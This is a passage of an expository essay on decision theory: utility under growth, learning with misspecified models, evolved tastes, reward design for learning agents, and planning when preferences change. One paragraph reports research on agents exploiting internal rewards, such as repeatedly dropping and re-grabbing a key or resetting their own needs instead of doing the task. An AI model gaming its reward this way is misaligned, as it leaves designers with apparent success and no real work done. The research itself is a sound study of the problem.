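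u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here η (eta) measures risk aversion. The function is linear when η = 0 and approaches the logarithm as η approaches 1. A growth maximiser should therefore have an η of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. In the preprint, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) gave the most likely values as 0.15 and 1.15, and reported that risk aversion rose in every participant. The average rise was 1.001 (95% credible interval 0.83 to 1.17).

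The raw choices fit Peters's prediction less closely than these estimates do. Maximising linear utility and maximising logarithmic utility required different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. The change supports Peters's prediction, but someone who consistently maximised linear utility would hardly ever have taken the logarithmic option on the additive day. The evidence that participants became more cautious when the gambles multiplied is therefore better than the evidence that they had linear utility when the gambles added.

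Doctor and colleagues criticised the preprint for applying expected utility to each gamble separately, as if participants received each result immediately. Participants received only the final sum, so a proper test would apply utility to that sum. Meder and colleagues consider it implausible that people lying in a brain scanner could keep track of all the possible totals. Doctor and colleagues agree that participants could not do the full calculation, but argue that the consequences of multiplicative gambles are harder to judge and that people tend to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear to them. The participants could therefore have become more cautious without any change in their utility functions.

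They also object to how Meder and colleagues modelled prospect theory, the psychological theory that people judge gains and losses separately and give probabilities more or less weight than they should. The researchers left out the weighting because every probability in the experiment was one half. But someone who gives a half-chance of the better prize a weight below one half will prefer an even chance of 60 or 40 to an even chance of 90 or 10, even if her utility for money is linear. The experiment therefore found only that growth maximisation predicted choices better than a simplified version of prospect theory.

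The limits on payment suggest another explanation. Participants could take home between 0 and 2,000 kroner for each day. On the additive day, these limits were equally far from the starting sum and cut off both large losses and large gains. On the multiplicative day, wealth could never fall below 0 anyway, so only the upper limit mattered. Anyone who knew about the limits would have had a reason to be more cautious on the multiplicative day, even with linear utility for money.

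A later experiment dealt with one weakness of the first by updating participants' wealth after every choice. *Are risk preferences optimal?* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2023) described a pilot with 11 participants and a plan to test up to 150 more. The researchers said in advance that stable risk preferences across the two conditions would count against their hypothesis. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence that people's utility functions shifted as predicted. A 2024 version of the paper also reported differences between participants that persisted across both conditions, so circumstances do not fully explain a person's attitude to risk. A replication by sceptics would carry more weight, because Peters and Oliver Hulme, who led the Copenhagen group, are among the authors.

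*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found that people under time pressure were more likely to make the growth-maximising choice when gambles multiplied their wealth. Time pressure made no difference when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts.

### Whether growth is the right aim

These experiments provide fairly good evidence that people take less risk when gains and losses compound. This counts against a descriptive theory that gives each person one utility function for money and applies it gamble by gamble. But Doctor and colleagues point out that economists have known since Allais that people violate expected utility theory, and many already use other theories to describe behaviour.

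The results do not show that the participants' preferences changed, either. Meder and colleagues interpret the shift as the effect of a stable preference for growing wealth in different circumstances. On that reading, the participants did have a fixed utility function, but over histories of wealth rather than single sums. Nor could the results show that it is rational to maximise growth, because they are evidence only of how people choose.

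Doctor and colleagues give an example in which maximising growth seems foolish. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving her with less than a cent. In each round of process B, her wealth has a 99.99% chance of growing tenfold and a 0.01% chance of shrinking by a factor of 10 to the power of 200,000. Process B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But the possible fall is so large that B's expected growth rate is lower than A's, so a growth maximiser has to choose A.

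An agent with logarithmic utility also has to choose A, so the example counts equally against Bernoulli's function. The example does not refute expected utility theory, because the theory allows other utility functions. For instance, if the agent's utility is the logarithm of the sum of her wealth and $1,000, she hardly cares whether she ends with a thousandth of a cent or even less, and she chooses B.

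Peters could reply that three rounds are too few for growth over time to matter. Given enough rounds, almost everyone who chose B would suffer the disaster. But real gamblers have limited time too. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) notes that the growth maximiser will certainly overtake everyone else eventually, but perhaps only long after the game has ended. People also have to live on their money in the meantime. Doctor and colleagues mention that people may want to avoid sharp temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children, and a single growth rate doesn't reflect either.

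The two sides disagree most clearly about a gambler who values every pound equally and stakes everything in Peters's game for 100 rounds. She will probably end with less than a pound. Peters thinks she is making a mistake about time. Under expected utility theory, she may understand the odds perfectly and think a tiny chance of £117 million or more is worth it. In that case she already knows she will probably lose, and to persuade her to stop we would have to convince her that her millionth pound is worth less to her than her first.

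## A factory manager with a mistaken model of the factory

The gambler in Peters's game at least knows the odds. In *Coping with Complexity* (1984), Michael Cohen and the political scientist Robert Axelrod considered an agent whose beliefs are wrong in a way she can't discover. They argued that she may get more of what she originally wanted if she also starts to want something else.

Their example is a factory manager who has a fixed number of labour hours to divide between production and maintenance. She wants the factory to produce as much as possible. She believes that if she assigns x units of labour to production, output will be

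−x² + bx

so extra production labour helps at first but eventually does harm, because too little is left for maintenance. She doesn't know b and estimates it from the factory's results. But someone is stealing a fixed amount of the output, which she has never considered. The true formula is

−x² + bx + c

where c is negative. The thief takes the same amount however she divides the labour, so the theft doesn't change which choice is best. Under either formula, output is highest at x = b/2.

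### How learning makes her worse off

Suppose that b is 10, c is −12.5, and the manager's first guess at b happens to be right. She starts with the best choice, x = 5, and expects an output of 25 but gets 12.5. Since her formula has no place for theft, she concludes that labour is less productive than she thought. An output of y from x units of labour fits her formula only if b = y/x + x, which here is 12.5/5 + 5 = 7.5. She revises her estimate to 7.5 and cuts labour to half of that, 3.75.

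| Round | Her estimate of b | Labour | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 10.94 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 11.11 | 9.72 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 9.77 | 8.98 |
| In the end | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

She starts with the correct b and the best choice, but learning from experience leads her away from both, and she ends up producing half of what she could. By then the factory produces exactly what she predicts, so she has no reason to doubt her formula. Statisticians call a model like hers misspecified. It does not include the true formula, so she cannot reach it by updating within the model.

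The example is extreme. If the thief took 8 instead of 12.5, she would settle at x = 4 and produce 16 out of a possible 17. If he took more than 12.5, she would never settle and would keep cutting labour until the factory ran at a loss.

### Valuing labour for its own sake

Now suppose the manager comes to value production labour itself, at 2.5 a unit, in addition to what it produces. She maximises output plus 2.5x, so she sets x to half the sum of 2.5 and her estimate of b. If she starts from x = 2.5, where she was stuck, she moves to 3.75, then 4.58, then 4.89, and settles at 5. The factory now produces 12.5, its maximum output.

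Her beliefs are still wrong. She ends up thinking b is 7.5, so she expects an output of 12.5 and still doesn't suspect a thief. Her estimate is too low by 2.5, but the value she puts on each unit of labour makes up the difference.

Redescription can't remove this preference change. The manager used to be indifferent between producing 12 with three units of labour and producing 12 with five, and now she prefers to use five.

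The manager doesn't know that 2.5 is the right value, so Cohen and Axelrod gave her a rule for adjusting it. If w is the value she puts on a unit of labour, then after round t

w_{t+1} = w_t + ((x_t − x_{t−1}) / |x_t|) · (D_t / x_t)

D is her surprise, the utility she got minus the utility she expected. The first fraction is the latest change in labour as a proportion of the current amount. If she has just cut labour and the result disappoints her, both fractions are negative, so their product is positive and she values labour more. If she has just added labour and is disappointed, she values it less. Dividing the surprise by the amount of labour dampens changes in w, which helps to stop it from diverging.

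In the example, a manager who starts at x = 5 and follows this rule comes to value labour at about 0.31 and settles at an output of 9.3. If she starts at x = 8, her early results surprise her more, and she comes to value labour at about 1.26 and settles at 11.7. A manager with fixed values ends at 6.25 from either start. Cohen and Axelrod report that the manager with changing values produced more from every starting point they considered plausible, and up to twice as much from some. She had the same advantage when they gave her a formula that was wrong in three other ways.

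They judged her success by both the old and the new utility function. At x = 5 she gets 12.5 by the old function and 25 by the new one, compared with 6.25 and 12.5 at x = 2.5. Doing better by the new function would prove little on its own, because an agent can always score well by coming to value whatever she does. For example, a manager who valued labour at 20 a unit would assign about 14.6 units and run the factory at a loss of 79, but the result would have a utility of 212 by her own function.

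### Would better beliefs do as well?

An obvious reply is that the manager should consider more hypotheses. If she allowed for a constant loss, she could find it from the first two rounds. Adding x² to each output gives 37.5 at 5 units of labour and 25 at 3.75 units. The difference is 12.5 over 1.25 units, so b is 10 and c is −12.5. She could then go back to x = 5 without any love of labour.

Her new value helps only while she is making the mistake it offsets. If she learned about the theft but still valued labour at 2.5 a unit, she would assign 6.25 units, and output would drop from 12.5 to 10.9.

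Cohen and Axelrod could answer that nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a factory. Their rule needs only the manager's surprise, so it can help even when she has never thought of the true explanation. But surprise could also prompt her to look for new explanations. The rule also doesn't help a manager who has already settled at x = 2.5 with fixed values, because the factory no longer surprises her.

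The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests another way to reconcile the manager with expected utility theory. Working out the best act takes time and effort, and an agent can save both by valuing things that usually go with good results. Someone who values obeying orders, carrying out her plans or keeping to her habits may reliably choose what a long calculation would have recommended. The manager's taste for labour might similarly serve as a rule of thumb for assigning a bit more labour than estimated.

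The comparison isn't exact, because the textbook's shortcuts save the agent a calculation, whereas the manager's calculation is easy and comes out wrong however carefully she does it. We could also test whether she has a rule of thumb or a new value by telling her about the thief. She would drop a rule of thumb and assign 5 units, but if she valued labour for its own sake, she would assign 6.25. Cohen and Axelrod's equations include the value of labour in what she maximises, so she would assign 6.25.

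The most serious objection is that output remains the measure of success. If a pill could make the manager value labour at 2.5 a unit, an adviser who knew about the theft and cared only about output would tell her to take it, just as someone who cares only about their health might take a pill that made them enjoy exercise. The adviser is maximising the expected value of a fixed utility function, and the manager's utility function is one of the things he can choose.

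This seems right, and it limits what the example proves. The example refutes the claim that an agent does best by a fixed utility function if she always consults it when she chooses, but not the claim that we should judge her choices by that function. The manager couldn't have reached the adviser's conclusion herself. When she is stuck at x = 2.5, she thinks b is 5, so she would expect the pill to raise labour to 3.75 and cut output from 6.25 to 4.7. Given her beliefs, she should refuse it. The change has to come from someone who knows more than she does, or from a process that doesn't need her approval.

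### Why animals enjoy the means

Natural selection is a process of that kind. Animals that happen to want the right things leave more offspring, whether or not they understand why. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) use this to explain why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake, even though only descendants count towards evolutionary success.

In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky opportunity to eat. Either choice may end in success, which we can think of as surviving long enough to reproduce. She receives imperfect signals about how likely success is each way, and turns all of them into estimates by the same rule. If success has a utility of 1 and accepting has an extra utility of k, she accepts whenever

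k + (estimated chance if she accepts − estimated chance if she rejects) > 0

If her estimates were perfect, the best k would be zero, since any other value would sometimes make her choose the worse option. If she always underestimates the advantage of eating by 0.1, the best k is 0.1, which cancels the error just as the manager's 2.5 did. Samuelson and Swinkels show that rewarding outcomes alone is best if the agent processes her signals flawlessly, and otherwise only by coincidence.

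The extra utility, k, needs to cover only the benefits the agent overlooks. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need a taste for courtship. Only mistakes in close decisions matter, because a small change in k can't alter the others. If an animal undervalues food by 0.3 when it is starving and will eat anyway, but by 0.05 when it is nearly indifferent, the best k is 0.05.

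Samuelson and Swinkels also consider why selection hasn't given us better beliefs instead of tastes. A slightly stronger taste for carrots is a small mutation, and selection can act on it without the animal knowing anything about vitamins. An innate understanding of how vitamin A affects the body would take vastly more trial and error. An individual can't learn everything in one lifetime either, since a famine may come only after many years of plenty. Larger brains also use more energy and make childbirth more dangerous. So the advice to consider more hypotheses works for a manager who is missing one term of a formula, but it is less useful to a creature that would need, by Samuelson and Swinkels' estimate, thousands of pages on nutrition.

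Their model can also produce tastes that depend on the rejected options, as the dinner guest's did. Suppose a man's beliefs about hunting are fairly reliable, because conditions change quickly and he can observe them, but his beliefs about famine are not. Selection should then make his beliefs guide him more when he decides whether to hunt than when he has food in front of him. It can do this by giving him pleasure when he eats a steak and discomfort when he leaves one uneaten. If the pleasure is worth 4 units and the discomfort is 3, he will refuse a steak at the table only if he thinks eating it would do more than 7 units of harm. If he stays at home instead of hunting, there is no steak to leave, so an expected harm of more than 4 units is enough to keep him there.

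The man may wish he had never entered a restaurant, even if he resists the steak. Samuelson and Swinkels say this inner conflict need not be an evolutionary error or the result of moving from the savannah to the city. The discomfort makes his decisions depend on his beliefs as much as those beliefs deserve.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, go further and argue that selection may favour a utility function that shifts during an individual's life. They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of pleasure and can't reliably detect small differences in it. Suppose pleasure runs from 0 to 1 and an agent confuses options less than 0.02 apart. If this scale covers outcomes from 0 to 100, she may confuse outcomes that differ by less than 2. If her earlier choices have narrowed the possible outcomes to between 40 and 60, stretching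 the scale over that range lets her detect differences of 0.4.

But foreseeing the adjustment could distort her earlier choices, because she might see little point in working for a better position if she knew her feelings would soon reset to it. Robson and Samuelson therefore expect selection to leave her unaware of the adjustment. They offer this as an explanation of why people expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. Like the manager, the agent does better by the original standard because she doesn't understand what is happening to her.

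### Giving a learning agent a different goal

These evolutionary models are hard to test on real animals because nobody observed the animals' ancestors. Computer scientists can test the general idea because they choose both an agent's purpose and its limitations. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and designers usually reward it for exactly what they want. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched for the reward function that led the agent to score best on a separate measure of fitness.

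In one experiment, Singh and colleagues defined an agent's fitness as the amount of food it ate. The agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contained food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

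The best of these functions rewarded eating, but also gave more reward for being hungry beside a half-open box than for being hungry with both boxes shut. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes, opening and emptying each in turn. Agents with the best reward that depended only on eating mostly waited by one box until it closed. The first group still did better when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Because they were rewarded for opening even empty boxes, they had already learned to move between the boxes and open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't always stop to eat.

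Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) set out to show in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that internal rewards compensate for an agent's limitations. Their agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. In one version, it could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and it didn't remember where it had already looked. The researchers added a reward for doing something it hadn't recently done in the same place.

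| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms did worse than one that moved at random, even though eating worms was the designer's only goal. The best reward that Sorg and colleagues found gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. The last row shows how much a better model of the world would improve performance.

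Another of their experiments resembles the factory more closely. The shortest route to the worm led through a dark room with two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. When the agent was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The researchers then added a penalty for places where the agent's recent predictions had been poor, and a small reward for trying unfamiliar actions so that it would still explore. The agent then took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the maximum possible without entering the room. It never learned how the dark room worked, but the penalty kept it out of the room, where its mistaken predictions had led it to act badly.

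That reward didn't need precise tuning. The same weights also worked in a world where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. The agent ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps there, compared with 81 under the weights chosen for that world and 34 when rewarded only for eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a reward that differed from its designer's goal. In a version where the agent could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, the novelty reward helped most when that number was intermediate. It didn't help an agent that could plan eight steps ahead, because the worm was never further away than that. This supports the view that a new goal substitutes for better thinking, and suggests that the substitute is worth having as long as agents have limits.

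To find these rewards, the researchers simulated the agent in its environment many times and kept the rewards that worked. The factory manager can't do this, since she runs the factory only once and has no accurate simulation of it. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a method closer to her situation, which uses the agent's experience to improve the reward function during its lifetime. The method still adjusts the reward to serve the designer's goal.

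A designer can also change the reward as the agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that starts by choosing actions at random. The designer first penalises the worst action and rewards all the others equally. Once the agent stops choosing the worst action, the designer penalises the next worst as well, and so on. The reward function changes every round, although the designer's ranking of the actions stays the same.

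Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, apply this approach to two familiar human failings, getting used to what we have and comparing it with something better. They simulated agents whose reward depended on their expectations and comparisons as well as on what they achieved, and found that these apparent flaws could help an agent learn and explore. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, quoted in Medical News Today's *humans desire to want more may serve an important purpose*, saw a drawback, because an agent that is never satisfied keeps devaluing what it has already achieved. In the simulations, constant comparison and a large number of similar options also made the agent dissatisfied and hurt its performance, according to Advanced Science News' *Always wanting more makes humans better learners*.

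When a reward differs from the designer's goal, the agent may also be able to collect the reward without serving the goal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines this problem for rewards based on reducing a need, like those in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The undiscounted total of these rewards can't exceed the need that the agent started with, but the agent may still exploit them. An agent that gets relief from picking up a key may drop the key and pick it up again, and one that can reset its own needs directly may do that instead of the task. After accounting for the rewards that the designers had attached to subgoals by hand, the paper found that making the agent's needs satiable didn't improve its exploration.

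## A person who is learning her tastes or expects them to change

Unlike the factory manager, people often foresee changes in their values. A woman may expect a new job to change what she cares about, or know that tomorrow she will give in to something she can resist today. She may also be unsure of her current tastes, which is easier for expected utility theory to handle.

### Finding out what one likes

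The theory of adaptive utility, which Cyert and DeGroot (1987) discuss in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* and first proposed in the 1970s, is for people who are uncertain about their own utility functions. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives it a precise form. Each utility function that the agent might have corresponds to a "state of mind" θ, and she assigns each state of mind a probability. The adaptive utility of an option d is its average over all of them:

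au(d) = Σ P(θ) · u(d | θ)

When she learns something about θ, she updates her probabilities for it. This changes her adaptive utility but not her true utility function, which is u(d | θ) for the actual θ.

Suppose that a diner's usual dish is worth 6 to her. She has never tried the curry, which she thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If she is eating at the restaurant only once, she should order her usual dish, because the curry is worth 5 on average. If she is eating there twice, she should try the curry first:

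| Plan | First meal | Second meal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dish both times | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Curry, then whichever she prefers | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 | 13 |

If she will eat there n times, she should start with the curry when her probability of liking it is above 3/(2n + 3), which is 60% for one meal, 43% for two and 13% for ten. Cyert and DeGroot describe this kind of exploration as an investment whose return is information.

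Suppose she orders the curry on Monday, learns that she doesn't like it, and orders her usual dish on Tuesday. Only her belief about whether she likes curry has changed, though an observer might think that her tastes had.

Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of how American households bought laundry detergent over three years. A model in which shoppers tried unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always bought what seemed best at the time. This is only weak evidence that people explore. The inventors of adaptive utility also hoped that it would explain people's choices in Allais's lotteries. Houlding doubts this, because people would have to learn something about their own preferences merely from being offered the lotteries.

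The average also makes sense only if the possible utility functions share a scale. If the diner dislikes curry, her utilities are 6 for the usual dish and 0 for the curry. Dividing both numbers by 10 would not affect her choices if she knew she disliked curry. But it would lower the adaptive utility of the usual dish to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.3, and she would order the curry even for a single meal. To fix the scale, Houlding has the agent consider hypothetical gambles that determine her tastes as well as what she gets. This is fairly easy for the diner, because she can assume that she will enjoy her usual dish as much as ever whether or not she likes curry. It would be harder for someone unsure whether she would be happier as a nun or a soldier, because there may be nothing she would value equally whichever tastes she turned out to have.

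### When waiting reverses a preference

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change just because time passes. Suppose a woman halves the value of any reward she has to wait for, however long the wait. She can have a reward worth 6 on day 1 or one worth 10 on day 2.

| | 6 on day 1 | 10 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Value on day 1 | 6 | 5 |

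On day 0 she plans to wait for the 10, but on day 1 she takes the 6. She has followed the same rule on both days and has not changed her mind about how good either reward will be when she gets it. Her ranking of the two dated rewards has still reversed, as the Friday trader's did, so this counts as a preference change.

Many other discounting rules have the same effect. A common one, which psychologists and economists use mainly to describe how people behave, divides a reward by one plus the delay. Under this rule, the two rewards are worth 3 and 3.33 on day 0, and 6 and 5 on day 1. Houlding reports that Strotz thought only discounting at a constant rate was justifiable, partly because it never produces such reversals. Other critics object to all discounting, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey blamed on "weakness of the imagination".

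The economist Peter Hammond gave a different example in 1976, about a potential addict. The man would most like to try a drug once and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and the worst outcome, as he sees it now, is to become addicted. But if he tries the drug, he will want to continue. His utilities might be as follows:

| | Before he tries the drug | After he has tried it |
|---|---|---|
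| Try it, then stop | 10 | 5 |
| Never try it | 6 | |
| Try it and continue | 0 | 8 |

His preferences would reverse even if he didn't discount the future at all, because the drug changes what he wants.

### Three ways to plan

The addict faces a simple decision tree. He first chooses whether to try the drug, and if he does, he then chooses whether to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes naive, sophisticated and resolute approaches to such trees.

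A naive chooser picks the path that looks best now and assumes that he will follow it. The naive addict tries the drug, intending to stop, and then continues. This outcome has a utility of 0 by his initial preferences, the worst result available. But naive choice can be reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo. Houlding describes a proposal by Hans Witsenhausen that people should act as if their present preferences will last and reconsider at each later decision. They then don't need to predict how their tastes will change, but this approach can commit them to something that is hard to reverse.

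A sophisticated chooser first predicts what he will choose later. The sophisticated addict sees that if he tries the drug he will continue, so trying it is worth 0 and not trying it is worth 6, and he never tries it. If he isn't sure how the drug will affect him, he can assign probabilities to his future preferences. If q is the probability that he will want to continue, trying the drug is worth 10 × (1 − q), so he should try it only if q is below 0.4. This is an ordinary expected utility calculation that uses his present utilities.

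In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ulysses would rather hear the sirens freely and then sail home than be tied to the mast. But he knows that once he hears them sing, he will want to stay and, if free, wouldn't leave, so he has his crew tie him up.

The woman in Strotz's example can predict on day 0 that she will take the 6, but she can't prevent it unless she has some way to bind herself. An offer to lock in the 10 would be worth up to 2 units to her on day 0, the difference between 5 and 3.

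A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. The resolute addict tries the drug and then stops, which gives him 10 by his original utilities. But to stop, he has to choose an option that is by then worth 5 to him over one worth 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether he can count on doing this, and compares sticking to an old plan against one's present preferences to honouring a sunk cost. If he cares about keeping his resolutions, his preferences at the later choice should already reflect that.

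Defenders of resolute choice usually have a different agent in mind, whose preferences are stable but violate independence, such as the man with the one-in-three chance of $3 million. If he can resolve to refuse the $1 million after surviving the draw, he can keep the gamble he prefers without paying the dealer's fee. The trader with cyclic preferences could likewise keep A for free, but only by turning down B at the last offer, when she has already avoided the fee. The plan gives her a reason to do that only if she values keeping to her plans. The addict's position is worse, because by the second choice his plan serves preferences he no longer has.

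Hammond later used decision trees to defend expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that only agents with expected utility preferences can plan, in every decision tree, to follow whichever path looks best at the start. This argument for dynamic consistency assumes that the agent expects her preferences over final outcomes to stay the same, so it does not count against the addict, who expects his to change. It can count against the man with the $3 million gamble, although some of his defenders reject the assumption that he must plan in the sophisticated way.

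### Whose values should decide

We judged the addict's plans by the utilities he had before trying the drug. His later utilities rank continuing above stopping. Both sets can satisfy the axioms, but the axioms apply only to utilities at a single time, so they can't determine which set he should use.

Most people would side with the earlier addict, but other cases are less clear. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he ages. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. His older self will disagree with him about what the land is for, whereas the woman in Strotz's example is merely impatient.

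Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can be stronger or weaker, and that past commitments are less binding when the connections are weak. If the nobleman's older self is almost a different person, it is less obvious that the young man may dispose of the older man's property. But the young man may also feel he has no more reason to respect his older self's wishes than a stranger's.

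In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers the reply that people's basic values never really change. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, but on both days he values the pleasure of eating. If a friend asks him on Monday what to deliver on Friday, he should therefore ask for chocolate. The same redescription made sense of the woman who paid for tea in the morning and wine in the evening. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke is that he was judging a future meal by his present taste.

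A constant value is harder to find in other cases. Pettigrew thinks the best candidate is getting what one wants at the time, but this leads to implausible advice. He describes a writer, Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but will stop caring about it once she finishes. She never has a finished novel while she still wants one, so if only satisfaction in the moment counts, the years of writing contribute nothing. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to write the book.

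Going by the values one will have later can also lead to bad advice. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding whether to conceive now or in three months. A child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She should clearly wait. But she would love whichever child she had and prefer having had it to having had any other, so she would be glad of either choice and can't use that to decide between them. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them.

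Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's writers, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, the novel would fall short of them, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had. Her later self would regret either choice, so she can't decide what to do by deferring to it.

### A weighted average of selves

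Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective made up of her past, present and future selves, each with its own values. In Pettigrew's formula, the utility of a possible course of events s is

U(s) = Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(s)

where Uᵢ is the utility function she has at time i if s happens, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. She then chooses the act with the highest expected value of U.

She uses only her present beliefs for the probabilities. Pettigrew explains the difference by comparing her to someone who decides on behalf of a group. The other members can't complain if he uses his own beliefs, as long as he has considered the evidence their beliefs provide, because they all want their beliefs to be true. But they can complain if he considers only his own values.

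Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now puts only slightly more value on conformity than on directing her own work. Conservation would suit her fairly well and leave her values as they are. Police work would frustrate her at first, but it would teach her to value conformity more, and would then suit her slightly better than conservation would have. Suppose her utilities are these:

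| | Present self | Later self in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 6 |
| Police | 3 | 7 |

If α is the weight she gives her present self and 1 − α the weight she gives her later self, conservation is worth 6 and police work is worth 3α + 7(1 − α) = 7 − 4α. She should join the police only if α is below 1/4. If only satisfaction at the time counted, she would have to join the police because she would value the work at 7 once she had done it long enough, however far it took her from her present values.

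One might object that Aneri's present utilities already include any concern for her later self, so she has nothing left to average. Pettigrew accepts that a constructivist about utility could say this, but he is a realist. On his view, her present values differ from the utilities she should use to decide, and she can use his formula to get from one to the other.

The answer still depends on the weights. The nobleman will sign away the land if he gives most of the weight to his present self, but not if he gives most of it to his older self. If he always favours whichever self is making the decision, the weights will shift as he ages and he will want to undo what he signed. Averaging therefore doesn't make him dynamically consistent. Pettigrew accepts this, and also that people like the nobleman can lose money by switching back and forth, but he denies that it makes them irrational.

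Fixed, equal weights would make the nobleman consistent. Pettigrew rejects them as a requirement because they would alienate a person from her own decisions. She would have to give a self fifty years from now, with whom she may share few memories or values, as much weight as the self who is choosing. The objection seems right for a choice of career, but less so for a pension, where the future self has to live on what the present one saves.

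How finely we describe the outcomes can also affect the result. Suppose a man is considering adopting a child who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. He will come to love the child's actual temperament before he can tell which it is. His later self will give a utility of 6 to having a child with that temperament and −10 to having a child with the other. If we describe the outcome as "he adopts", his later self values it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. If we list the two temperaments as separate outcomes, his later self values each at 6, because in both cases he has the kind of child he loves. Pettigrew recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of one's selves will care about. This is stricter than Joyce's rule, which requires only the details that matter to the agent when she chooses.

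### Choosing what one can't imagine

To use his formula, the prospective parent needs to know how much his later self will value having a child, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that he can't. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if one can learn what it is like only by having it. Eating durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is a minor example, and becoming a parent is a major one. Parenthood can also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what one values. If part of parenthood's value lies in what it is like, someone who has never been a parent doesn't know one of the utilities the calculation requires.

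Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply that he can treat this utility as one more thing he is uncertain about, much as the diner treats her taste for curry. Suppose that being a parent is worth −12 to 30% of parents, 3 to 60% and 10 to 10%. If he has no reason to think he is unusual, and is sure that his application to adopt would succeed, adopting has an expected utility of

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

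If remaining childless is worth 0 to him, he should not adopt, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively.

Unlike the diner, the prospective parent can't try parenthood once and then go back to his old life, so he has less to gain from exploring and more reason to ask other parents first. According to Pettigrew, Paul objects that someone who bases such a decision on statistics about other people gives up his own point of view and chooses inauthentically. She compares him to someone who settles a moral question by following the majority. Pettigrew answers that the comparison fails because the prospective parent uses the statistics only as evidence about his own values. This seems right. If he has his mother's temperament and she hated raising children, he would be foolish to ignore that, and taking it into account wouldn't make him any less himself.

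Paul suggests that people should make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that matters about the decision, such as its moral value and its effect on one's long-term goals. Not knowing one of the considerations is an odd reason to ignore the ones we do know.

The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a different objection to the use of statistics. As Pettigrew explains, she thinks that rational decisions must rest on probabilities that amount to knowledge. Suppose you know that about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, and conclude that a man you have just met has a 0.7% chance of dying in that time. You don't know that this is his chance, because you can't rule out that the rate is quite different for men, or for people of his age. Similarly, the prospective parent can't rule out that people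 like him value parenthood more or less than parents in general do.

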